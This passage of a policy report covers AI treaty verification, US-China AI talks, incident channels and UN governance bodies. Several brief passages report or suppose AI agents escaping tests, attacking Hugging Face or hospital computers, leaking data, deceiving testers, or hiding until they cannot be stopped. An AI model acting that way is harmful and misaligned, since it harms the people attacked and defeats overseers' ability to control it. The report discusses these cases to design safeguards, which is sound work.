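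Getting from there to superintelligence would take much longer, because researchers also need chips for their experiments. The AI Futures Project estimates that tenfold computing power makes AI improve itself about five times as fast. If so, a covert project with 1.5% of the world's chips would advance about six times more slowly than a leading developer with a fifth of them, and about 19 times more slowly than a hypothetical project with all of them. A year of the faster project's progress would therefore take the covert project about six years in the first case and 19 in the second. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that a covert project would need more than a decade, which falls between these two results. That estimate is sensitive to how close AI was to superintelligence when the agreement began.

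Kokotajlo has a good reply to people who think a covert project could succeed much sooner. If a few hidden chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the giant data centres of today's leading companies could do it in months, so anyone who believes this should worry even more about the present race. The argument helps to show that an agreement is safer than no agreement, but not that it would be safe.

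The hidden chips matter less if the declared stock grows. If the declared chips in the example doubled three times, from 19.7 million to about 158 million, while the hidden stock stayed at 300,000, the hidden share would fall from 1.5% to about 0.2%. Developers who obeyed the rules could stay far ahead of the covert project and use their own AI systems to defend against it.

This works only if the declared chips are allowed to make AI more capable. Under a worldwide halt like the one MIRI proposes, a covert project would be the only one still advancing, and its small share of chips would matter more each year. Growth in the world's chip stock also doesn't make the 300,000 chips less powerful. If any badly controlled superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, so could one built with only 0.2% of the world's chips.

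### What counting chips misses

A researcher can work out a better training method with a notebook and a few chips. Inspectors would not notice, and the method could make every hidden chip more useful. Plan A requires developers to publish their research, which helps outsiders spot dangerous work but also gives a covert project many of the developers' discoveries. An agreement that kept methods secret would reduce that problem but make it harder to see what developers were doing.

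Theft is a more immediate gap. Training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so a thief could skip the stage that is easiest to detect. Scher and Thiergart therefore list protection against theft among the measures governments should start on early. One method is to limit how fast data can leave a building. A model with a trillion parameters might fill two terabytes, which would take more than 60 years to send at one kilobyte a second. But that limit would allow only a few hundred words a second, so it would suit a research site much better than one that serves millions of customers.

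Developers may eventually not need unusual hardware to train advanced AI. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient every year, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 14 in six years, fewer than the 16 that MIRI would let anyone keep without monitoring. Inspectors would then have to watch ordinary computer rooms as well as giant data centres. Astral Codex Ten accepts that such agreements become impossible once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI. Chip tracking can provide time to do safety research or build stronger institutions, but it probably can't provide permanent protection.

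### Who judges the evidence?

Plan A's supporters call its verification trustless, meaning that it should work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Friedman objects that governments would still have to trust the original declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever decides what counts as a breach. Someone has to judge whether a gap in the accounts is a clerical error or a sign of a hidden project, and may work for a government that wants a particular answer. A president who is proud of the agreement has a reason to accept a weak explanation, just as one who wants to leave it has a reason to reject a good one.

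*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can detect a nuclear missile launch, and that each side knows the other can detect it. Evidence of dangerous AI research, by contrast, would come from experts who are likely to disagree. Kokotajlo worries that developers could persuade a small team of auditors that dangerous training was harmless safety research. He proposes publishing the activity logs of research sites as they are produced, so that rival companies and foreign governments can read them too. More readers would notice more suspicious activity, but they would also raise more false alarms, and some would have a commercial reason to do so.

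False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 sites, one of which is breaking the rules. Their test detects 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of compliant sites. On average it produces about ten false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so an alarm has only an 8% chance of being real. If inspectors then apply a second, equally accurate and independent test, a site that fails both has an 89% chance of being in breach. This is why Baker and colleagues want several layers of verification that don't depend on each other. A second test that relied on the same site records as the first would add much less.

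An agreed procedure could build such follow-up checks in. Suppose sensors at a declared data centre show that it used 8% more electricity than its declared work should need. The cause could be a faulty sensor, poor cooling or secret training. The parties might handle the case like this:

1. They have already agreed how large a discrepancy opens an investigation, so neither can move the threshold to suit itself.
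2. The host country has five days to explain. In the meantime, it preserves all records and suspends the disputed work.
3. Inspectors visit the site and run a check that doesn't use the original sensors.
4. A technical panel, with members from both countries and some whom both accepted in advance, publishes its conclusion and how confident it is. It does not recommend a punishment.
5. If the host refuses access after the deadline, the refusal itself counts as a breach.
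6. Governments choose a response from an agreed scale, which starts with extra inspections.

Baker and colleagues would also require several parties to approve any enforcement that works through the monitoring equipment, such as switching off chips. Otherwise one government could use a doubtful finding to disable a rival's data centres.

The panel may still split along national lines, so the agreement needs a default for that case. The cautious default would be to keep the disputed work suspended, but that would let a country delay a competitor's project with a weak accusation. To discourage this, the parties could allow each country to request only a few suspensions a year, and take one away whenever the panel finds its accusation baseless.

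## Can the United States and China cooperate while competing?

In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union began inspecting each other's missile bases while each still aimed thousands of nuclear warheads at the other. Enemies can evidently cooperate on a dangerous technology. Whether the United States and China can do so on AI depends partly on how much AI resembles the technologies that earlier rivals brought under control.

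### What earlier rivals managed

| Agreement | What it limited | How parties checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (proposed 1946) | All dangerous nuclear work, which an international authority would own or control | Inspections by the authority | Never adopted |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (in force 1970) | The spread of nuclear weapons beyond five states | Inspections of declared nuclear material | Still in force; nine states have nuclear weapons |
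| Biological Weapons Convention (in force 1975) | All biological weapons | No inspections | Still in force; the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale |
| START I (in force 1994) and New START (in force 2011) | American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | Satellites, data exchanges and inspections | Deep cuts; New START expired in February 2026 |
| Montreal Protocol (in force 1989) | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | National reports and measurements of the air | Still in force; use of these chemicals is down by about 99% |

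The Baruch Plan failed largely because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about the order of the steps. The United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to give them up once an international authority was running and no state could veto a punishment. That would have required the Soviets to stop their own programme and admit inspectors while their rival still had the bomb. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, which would have meant disarming without knowing what the Soviets were building. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

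The Non-Proliferation Treaty did better because states that gave up nuclear weapons could get help with nuclear power and gained some assurance about their neighbours. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, though American promises to defend allies also helped keep the number down. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency at first checked mainly the material that states declared, and missed Iraq's secret programme until after the Gulf War of 1991. Stronger inspection rules followed in 1997. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

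The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme from a scientist who defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Inspections would have helped, but less than they do with missiles, because the same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would fail to catch cheating and would expose drug companies' secrets.

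Missiles are much easier to count. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. The treaty worked technically but collapsed for political reasons. Nuclear diplomacy has continued since the treaty expired. Trump, Xi and Putin reached agreements that covered nuclear risks at a meeting in November, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

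The Montreal Protocol had the advantage that companies could replace the banned chemicals. DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits from 1986, when it was working on substitutes. Countries outside the agreement faced trade restrictions, while poorer members got extra time and money. Cheating could also be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising, and measuring stations in South Korea and Japan later helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell.

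### What the successes shared

START and the Montreal Protocol both limited things that outsiders could count or measure without relying on a rival's word. All three successful regimes also gave members a reason to stay even when they distrusted each other, and none required them to stop competing. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building better missiles, and chemical companies kept competing for customers.

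In AI, as in biology, the same equipment can serve peaceful and dangerous purposes. A data centre that runs a hospital's software today could train a forbidden model next month, so inspectors have to check how chips are used as well as count them. If an AI agreement relied on declarations alone, a country could violate it in secret, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention.

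Private developers are a smaller obstacle to an agreement than they look. Nuclear inspectors visit commercial power stations, and the Montreal Protocol changed what private companies could make. The new problem is that AI companies understand the most dangerous systems better than their governments do. A president signing a missile treaty could ask his own generals what the country would give up, but for an AI treaty he would have to ask companies that stand to lose money from it.

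The speed of AI progress may be the hardest difference from nuclear arms control to overcome. The START I talks opened in 1982, and the treaty was signed in 1991. Suppose negotiators proposed a limit on the number of operations used to train a model, and AI algorithms became three times as efficient every year. After nine years of talks, developers could stay within that limit and still train a model that would originally have required almost 20,000 times as many operations. New START took only about a year to negotiate because it reused much of the earlier treaty, including its inspection methods. An AI agreement has no such predecessor, so work that officials do now on definitions and inspections could save time later.

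### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to their separate accounts, the Americans raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, still sees the meeting as a cautious but meaningful step because it made AI a regular subject of official talks (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons.

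The Geneva meeting had no second round. Talks came up again in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing and the two presidents agreed to start a new dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles the issue for the United States, announced a "protocol" for AI safety and said the two countries could talk because the United States was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun avoided ranking the two, describing them as major AI powers that should work together on both development and governance, as the Chinese news site Guancha reports in *美财长大放厥词* (2026).

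Bessent made a firmer proposal when he met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Each government would notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent left chip export controls out of the proposal. The Chinese account, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026), called the wider exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

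Xi's state visit to Washington followed three days later. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), published by China's state news agency, Xinhua, gives the official Chinese list of results. AI is the seventh of the eight items. The item says that the two sides will set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", hold the next exchange in November, and establish a channel for AI incidents, though it does not define an incident.

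In its own version, the White House said the leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list mentions only AI. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the two texts probably cover the same systems. But negotiators who wanted to limit superintelligence in the usual sense would first have to explain which meaning they intended.

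On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include sharing good practice in testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted it to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. Trump said they had agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). But he also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

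### What is in writing

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on a rule for military AI. He said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account of the same meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military AI. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more about AI risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control. Voice of America did not find the military agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

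| Subject | In writing | Only in officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Humans keep control of the decision to use them (both governments, November 2024) | |
| AI dialogue | Exchange of views on AI (both governments, September 2026) | Sharing of methods for testing models before release (Bessent) |
| Incident channel | Agreement to set one up (both governments, September 2026) | Prompt warnings about serious incidents (Bessent) |
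| Human control of AI | Xi's call for both countries to ensure it (China, November 2026) | "Minimum guardrails" (Trump) |
| Military AI | | A human involved in every major operation (Bessent) |

The difference matters because Bessent's successor, or a Chinese general, could deny that the military promise was ever made. Even if both governments stand by it, they would have to define "major" and "involved". An officer who approves 500 targets an hour is involved in every strike, but has only about seven seconds to consider each. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the rule would work.

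The September texts commit the governments to talk and to build a channel, and a government could honour both commitments without making any AI system safer. But the texts also give officials on each side a mandate to contact the other, which they lacked a year ago. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggests an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two presidents. His remarks appear in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

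### How an incident channel would work

Both countries have had incidents worth reporting. Besides the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists a case in which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, acted outside the limits of a test. In another case, a Kimi model sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. According to Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026), Bessent thinks this helped convince Beijing that its own models were dangerous.

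Suppose that agents escape from a test at an American company and start breaking into the computers of Chinese hospitals. A working channel might handle it like this:

1. **Detection.** The company notices that its agents have reached the internet, or a hospital notices the intrusion.
2. **Classification.** The company tells the American government, which compares the case with an agreed scale. An escape that the company has already contained might need only a written report within a week, while an attack still under way abroad would need a call at once.
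3. **Notification.** A duty officer in Washington calls a named counterpart in Beijing. The officer describes which systems are affected and how to recognise the agents, and states that nobody ordered the attack.
4. **Response.** The company shuts the agents down. Chinese engineers disconnect the infected computers and send back technical evidence, and Chinese commanders hold off any retaliation while the two sides compare what they know.
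5. **Follow-up.** Both governments receive a report on the cause, so that other developers can fix the same weakness.

In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun says that designated contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures would help the two sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. He thinks an alert channel could work before the two sides trust each other, as long as they accept that both are vulnerable. His colleague Xiao Qian also worries that a government could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack.

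Little of this exists yet. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union shows how specific such rules can be. It required each country to announce every launch of a long-range ballistic missile at least 24 hours in advance, with the planned date, launch area and impact area. An AI version could require advance notice of the riskiest tests, such as those that set hundreds of agents to hack a simulated network. Routine notices would also keep the channel in regular use before any crisis.

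### What a channel cannot do

A government can report only incidents it knows about, and California's 15-day limit for reporting most incidents is too long for an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told Lim and Kok that the proposal lacks a role for private companies, which usually learn of incidents first.

An AI crisis line also works only if the other side answers. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Chinese officials may want to show anger in a crisis, when American officials want to exchange facts. One remedy is to have engineers or a civilian cybersecurity agency run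 the AI line, because they can take a technical report without seeming to forgive the other country.

Governments could also misuse the line. A state could order an attack and call it an accident, and a state warned about an unknown software flaw could exploit the flaw until someone repaired it. To limit the second risk, the caller could first send the information needed to block the agents, then describe the flaw once a repair was ready. The suspicion that an "accident" was deliberate would be harder to remove, but evidence such as the agents' activity logs would help more than any assurance.

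A channel doesn't slow anyone down either. Alder and Birch, the two companies whose models deceive their testers, could warn each other about every escape and still release on schedule. Harjani expects the competition to change little.

### Chips as leverage and obstacle

American officials present export controls as a safety measure. Bessent told CNBC that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that criminals or spies use for cyberattacks, AsiaOne reports. Nvidia's second-tier H200 is still the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence.

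The newest US chip controls took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Chinese developers had been able to rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing them. The Commerce Department now requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources cited by The Business Times say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it can no longer rent these chips at all.

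Chinese experts see such measures as part of the danger. Xiao Qian writes that Washington has moved from governing innovation to strategic competition, and that treating every technology as a security matter deepens mistrust and splits the world's researchers into camps. Lim and Kok report that Beijing says it takes safety seriously but objects to anything that could stop it from catching up. China also has leverage. In June, it restricted exports of goods with military uses to ten American organisations, including two important rare-earth companies, and barred 46 American companies from government contracts. Guancha describes both measures as a response to the Pentagon's decision to label Chinese technology companies as military.

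In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues against offering China chips in exchange for work on AI safety. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, thinks safety work requires a real and lasting desire to solve the problem. A government that tested its models only to please a foreign negotiator would do it badly. If Chinese officials want only chips, he would walk away from the negotiations.

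Trading chips for promises also has a practical problem. If China received 100,000 chips in return for admitting inspectors and expelled the inspectors a year later, it would keep the chips. Rented computing avoids this problem because the data centre's owner can cut off the customer. The November rule might therefore be useful in a bargain. The United States could grant licences to Chinese developers who accept agreed tests, and withdraw them if the developers stop. But China would be exchanging lasting openness for access that a president could cancel overnight, and might well prefer to build its own chips. Bessent has already noted a "paucity of orders" for the H200 and thinks this preference is the reason. Every chip that China designs and makes itself also leaves American officials with less influence and fewer sales records to check.

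### Copying, military use and suspicion

On 8 September, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the outputs of American ones. The companies included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation groundless.

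The dispute makes it harder to cooperate even on testing. Chinese testers with generous access to an American model could use its answers to train a rival model, but with only a few hundred answers they might learn too little to judge its safety. The two countries could avoid this problem by exchanging descriptions of tests and running them on their own models, but each would then have to rely on the other's report of the results.

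Chinese scholars are more cautious than Bessent about military AI. Sun would build on the principle that humans control nuclear weapons. He would not rush into technical cooperation, because neither country will reveal much about its most sensitive weapons. He suggests inviting Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle, then extending it to other strategic weapons. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Instead, experts could divide the command process into steps, such as spotting a launch, assessing it and recommending a response, and agree on where AI is too dangerous to use.

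Each government also suspects that the other talks about safety to gain an advantage. In June, Bessent said that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He added that China was willing to talk only because the United States led, so the United States had to keep its lead. Guancha's headline accused him of talking nonsense. To Beijing, such remarks make it look as though the Americans want an agreement that preserves the present order. China had already described the American campaign for pacing as a Cold War tactic.

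Some American supporters of dialogue give China another reason to worry. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the embassy in Beijing, said that talks give the United States "visibility" into China's successes and failures. She asked whether Americans wanted to lose the chance to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Her remarks may persuade sceptics in Washington, but a Chinese official could quote them as a reason to send people who reveal nothing.

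A government can reduce such suspicion by proposing rules that would mainly burden its own companies. The United States could propose a waiting period that applied first to the most capable models, and China could propose safeguards for open-weight models. Bessent believes Beijing had not realised how powerful its open models were, so such a proposal from China is more plausible than it was a year ago.

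### What to try next

Sheehan calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would regulate its own developers for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and officials would meet to compare methods. The Americans could explain how they test whether a model can design a new pathogen or evade control, and the Chinese could explain how their government has registered and tested models for years without greatly slowing the country's companies. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. If a technique were too sensitive to share, officials could discuss their general approach to testing.

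He doesn't expect officials to believe each other's promises, but a long technical conversation shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. If Chinese experts can explain how they test for loss of control, where the test fails and what they tried next, the Americans have some evidence that the work exists. Without it, each government will assume the other is ignoring safety in order to win.

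Such reassurance could prevent a race if the two countries are in a stag hunt, but not if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. National self-interest also doesn't motivate countries to adopt measures that mainly protect foreigners. Sheehan accepts that the approach may not be enough and treats binding agreements as a bonus.

The research organisation RAND has proposed contingency frameworks, which are joint plans for responding to events that have not happened yet. For example, the two governments could agree now that if an AI system copied itself to computers in both countries, each would isolate the machines on its territory, preserve the evidence and suspend similar training runs for 30 days. Neither would have to slow down today, and officials would already have a procedure to follow in an emergency. A sceptical government might accept this because it expects never to have to comply.

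The weakness is the trigger, because after a real incident one side might deny that the event met the definition, particularly if its own company was ahead. A framework can contain an escape that engineers notice within hours, but it is little use when there is no time to respond, as with a system that hides until nobody can stop it. Joint exercises would reveal some of these problems early and take much less effort than a treaty.

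A binding deal would set limits in advance and punish violations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed halt and Plan A are both such deals. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, waiting for a first incident is reckless because only limits agreed beforehand would help. But a deal would need inspections that neither country is ready for, and in the United States a formal treaty also needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. If negotiators demanded everything at once, they could repeat the argument over the Baruch Plan. China might refuse to stop while the United States was ahead, and the United States might refuse to give up its lead before inspections worked.

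The three approaches suit different beliefs about when dangerous AI will arrive. If it is ten years away, the two governments can compare methods first, then rehearse for emergencies, and negotiate limits once inspectors have reliable tools. But the AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027. If dangerous AI could come that soon, years of preliminary talks would end too late. The governments could save time by developing inspection tools while they talk, since every serious limit will require that research and doing it doesn't commit either government to a limit.

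Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could settle who answers the incident line, what counts as an incident and how quickly each side must report one. Neither country would have to give up chips or models, or delay its research, to agree on these points.

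## How can other countries and the public take part?

Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing could cover most frontier development. The agreement would still depend on other countries, because they make and trade chips and host data centres. How AI turns out would also affect their citizens.

### Small groups and universal bodies

A small group can agree faster because fewer governments can object. Suppose a proposal needs everyone's consent and each government independently has a 5% chance of refusing. Ten governments would all accept it about 60% of the time. With 163, the number of countries that sent delegations to the UN's first meeting on AI governance, the chance falls to about one in 4,300. The real odds are better because governments bargain and follow their allies. But negotiators often reach agreement by deleting whatever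 anyone dislikes, until the text requires very little of anyone.

A small group loses legitimacy and reach. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, count 118 countries outside the existing international initiatives on AI governance. They accept that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and the G7 can move faster on technical standards. But they expect clubs to write rules that reflect the interests of the few countries and companies that already have power.

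Some rules depend on wide participation more than others. Most countries outside an agreement could not train a frontier model, so a limit on training would lose little without them. Their absence would weaken chip tracking much more, because smugglers could route chips through a single country with lax customs checks.

Small groups don't always take on harder subjects, either. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* of AI summits lists safer AI for children and young people as the theme of the G7 meeting in June 2026. Child protection also stood out at the UN meeting a month later, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

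The two approaches can work together if a small group writes the rules and lets others join on fair terms. The Montreal Protocol did something similar by giving poorer members extra time and money. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) favour this kind of network over one central body because they think only distributed cooperation can keep up with the technology.

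### What the existing bodies can decide

| Body | Who takes part | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Governments, companies and researchers whom the host invites | Voluntary declarations and promises |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members, including the United States but not China | How members test models together |
| OECD reporting scheme | Companies that volunteer | Which questions companies answer about their safety work |
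| UN scientific panel | 40 independent experts | What to say about the evidence, but not what governments should do |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies and civil society | Nothing binding, and it cannot negotiate treaties |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding members, including China | Cooperation among its members |

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that recognised the dangers of frontier AI. On the second day, a smaller group without China agreed with leading companies to work on testing new models before release. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to stop developing a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Some of them did not publish a framework by the deadline,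 the Paris summit of February 2025.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* credits the summits' early results to their unusual format, regular schedule and ability to obtain concrete promises from governments and companies. Later summits were larger and covered more subjects. The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration in Paris. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 produced another declaration, and governments have announced hosts through 2028.

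Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a follow-up to the Oxford memo, that each host still sets the agenda and there is no permanent secretariat. A host can therefore drop a subject that the previous host thought urgent, and nobody has the job of checking whether past promises were kept. They recommend a permanent secretariat and two tracks, so that a large public meeting does not crowd out technical work on frontier AI.

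*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) describes how the American and British AI safety institutes signed the first formal partnership of this kind in April 2024, promising to share test data and to jointly test models by attacking them. A ten-member network of institutes followed that November. In one joint exercise, which Singapore led, testers tried two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, and found their safeguards slightly weaker outside English. Testers in Silicon Valley could easily have missed this, so the exercise is good evidence that countries without frontier developers can contribute expertise. But the network can't order a company to fix what it finds, and both models in the exercise were already public.

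In 2023, the G7 countries agreed on the Hiroshima AI Process code of conduct for AI developers. Companies that join the OECD's reporting framework answer the same questions about how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes their answers. The OECD (2026) presents this as a way to turn principles into practice. The shared questions make companies easier to compare, but companies describe their own work and face no penalty for not joining.

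The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel wrote its first report in three months. According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, the panel warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel's work overlaps with the *International AI Safety Report*, but the panel has to present its findings at every Global Dialogue, so governments that never attended a summit will hear them.

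### What the Geneva meeting produced

The same UN resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to work on safety, red lines, capacity and transparency.

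The main result was an 18-page summary, which the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, released on 8 September. The UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's technology office, lists the four points on which they saw governments converging:

- AI promises a great deal for development but has wide-ranging effects that governments must weigh against its benefits.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
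- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of these points includes a test, threshold or limit for frontier models. Even on human rights, governments agree less than they appear to. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on an international law blog, found no reference to human rights in the statements of Japan or the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay all wanted AI to be grounded in human rights law. The co-chairs could still report convergence because governments did not have to negotiate the summary line by line.

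EJIL: Talk! finds more agreement on access to AI, where the UN could obtain commitments. It finds very little in the statements about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace and security.

Governments face a harder task at the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations "to agree on common understandings on priority areas", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The result will feed into a UN review of digital policy in September. A useful understanding would be narrow. Governments could agree, for example, that a country whose company loses control of an AI agent should warn affected countries within 24 hours. That would extend to other countries the incident channel that Washington and Beijing are building.

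### China's new organisation

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025 and launched it in Shanghai in July 2026, ten days after the Geneva meeting. Enodo Economics' *Everyone Is Watching the Wrong AI Race* counts 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy. Asia Times (2026) reports partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, which is consistent if the 29 include China.

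President Xi called AI a global public good, promoted open-source AI and offered developing countries thousands of training places. The offer is attractive to governments that cannot afford American models or fear losing access to them. Enodo Economics sees the organisation as the diplomatic side of a plan to spread cheap Chinese AI and Chinese standards. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, calls the organisation a rival governance body.

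The organisation can't limit frontier AI development as long as it leaves out the American companies. But it could improve the safety of open-weight models, where China matters most. Its members could ask Chinese developers to test these models for dangerous capabilities before publishing them. China would then be responding to its own partners rather than giving in to Washington. Members that depend on free Chinese models may be reluctant to ask.

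### A broader kind of roadmap

Camelli and de Mooij, who work at New York University's Center on International Cooperation, want the UN Dialogue to produce a Global AI Governance Roadmap. Their roadmap covers much more than frontier safety. It has three pillars, which deal with risks, rewards and rules, and two annexes under each:

| Pillar | Annex | What it would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Managing risks | I. Frontier AI evaluation | Common tests, risk categories and thresholds for disclosure |
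| | II. Information integrity | Expectations for authentic content, fair elections and online platforms |
| Distributing rewards | III. Access to infrastructure | Regional training centres, shared compute, data in many languages and a voluntary fund |
| | IV. AI in public services | Minimum standards for buying, auditing and overseeing government AI |
| Aligning rules | V. Compatible regulation | Common documents, and templates for recognising each other's rules |
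| | VI. Institutions | A map of existing bodies and three ways to coordinate them |

Only the first annex resembles the roadmap that frontier developers would need, and it deals with testing and disclosure rather than limits on speed. But the wider design gives most governments a reason to take part. A minister from a country with no large data centre may care little about how models recognise tests, but a lot about shared compute.

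Linking the subjects means that a dispute over one can delay the others. In 2025, members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement but could not open it for signature until they had negotiated an annex on sharing viruses and the medicines developed from them. If the six annexes could take effect separately, testing could begin before the funding was settled. But rich countries could then adopt the safety annex and ignore the fund. One compromise would be to start both annexes on the same day with small first steps, such as one shared test and one regional computing centre.

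Camelli and de Mooij want annexes that governments can negotiate and implement, but they acknowledge that the Dialogue was designed as an informal forum without negotiations. It also received no new money from the UN's regular budget. Governments could use the Dialogue to agree on an outline, but they would need a separate mandate to turn the outline into commitments.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) is a comparable plan from a Chinese-led group. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of an annual meeting hosted by the Chinese government. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and contributors came from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. Like Camelli and de Mooij, they put the UN at the centre and treat safety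 and equal access as parts of the same problem. They are much more critical of export controls, which they blame for a zero-sum mindset that leaves less room for cooperation.

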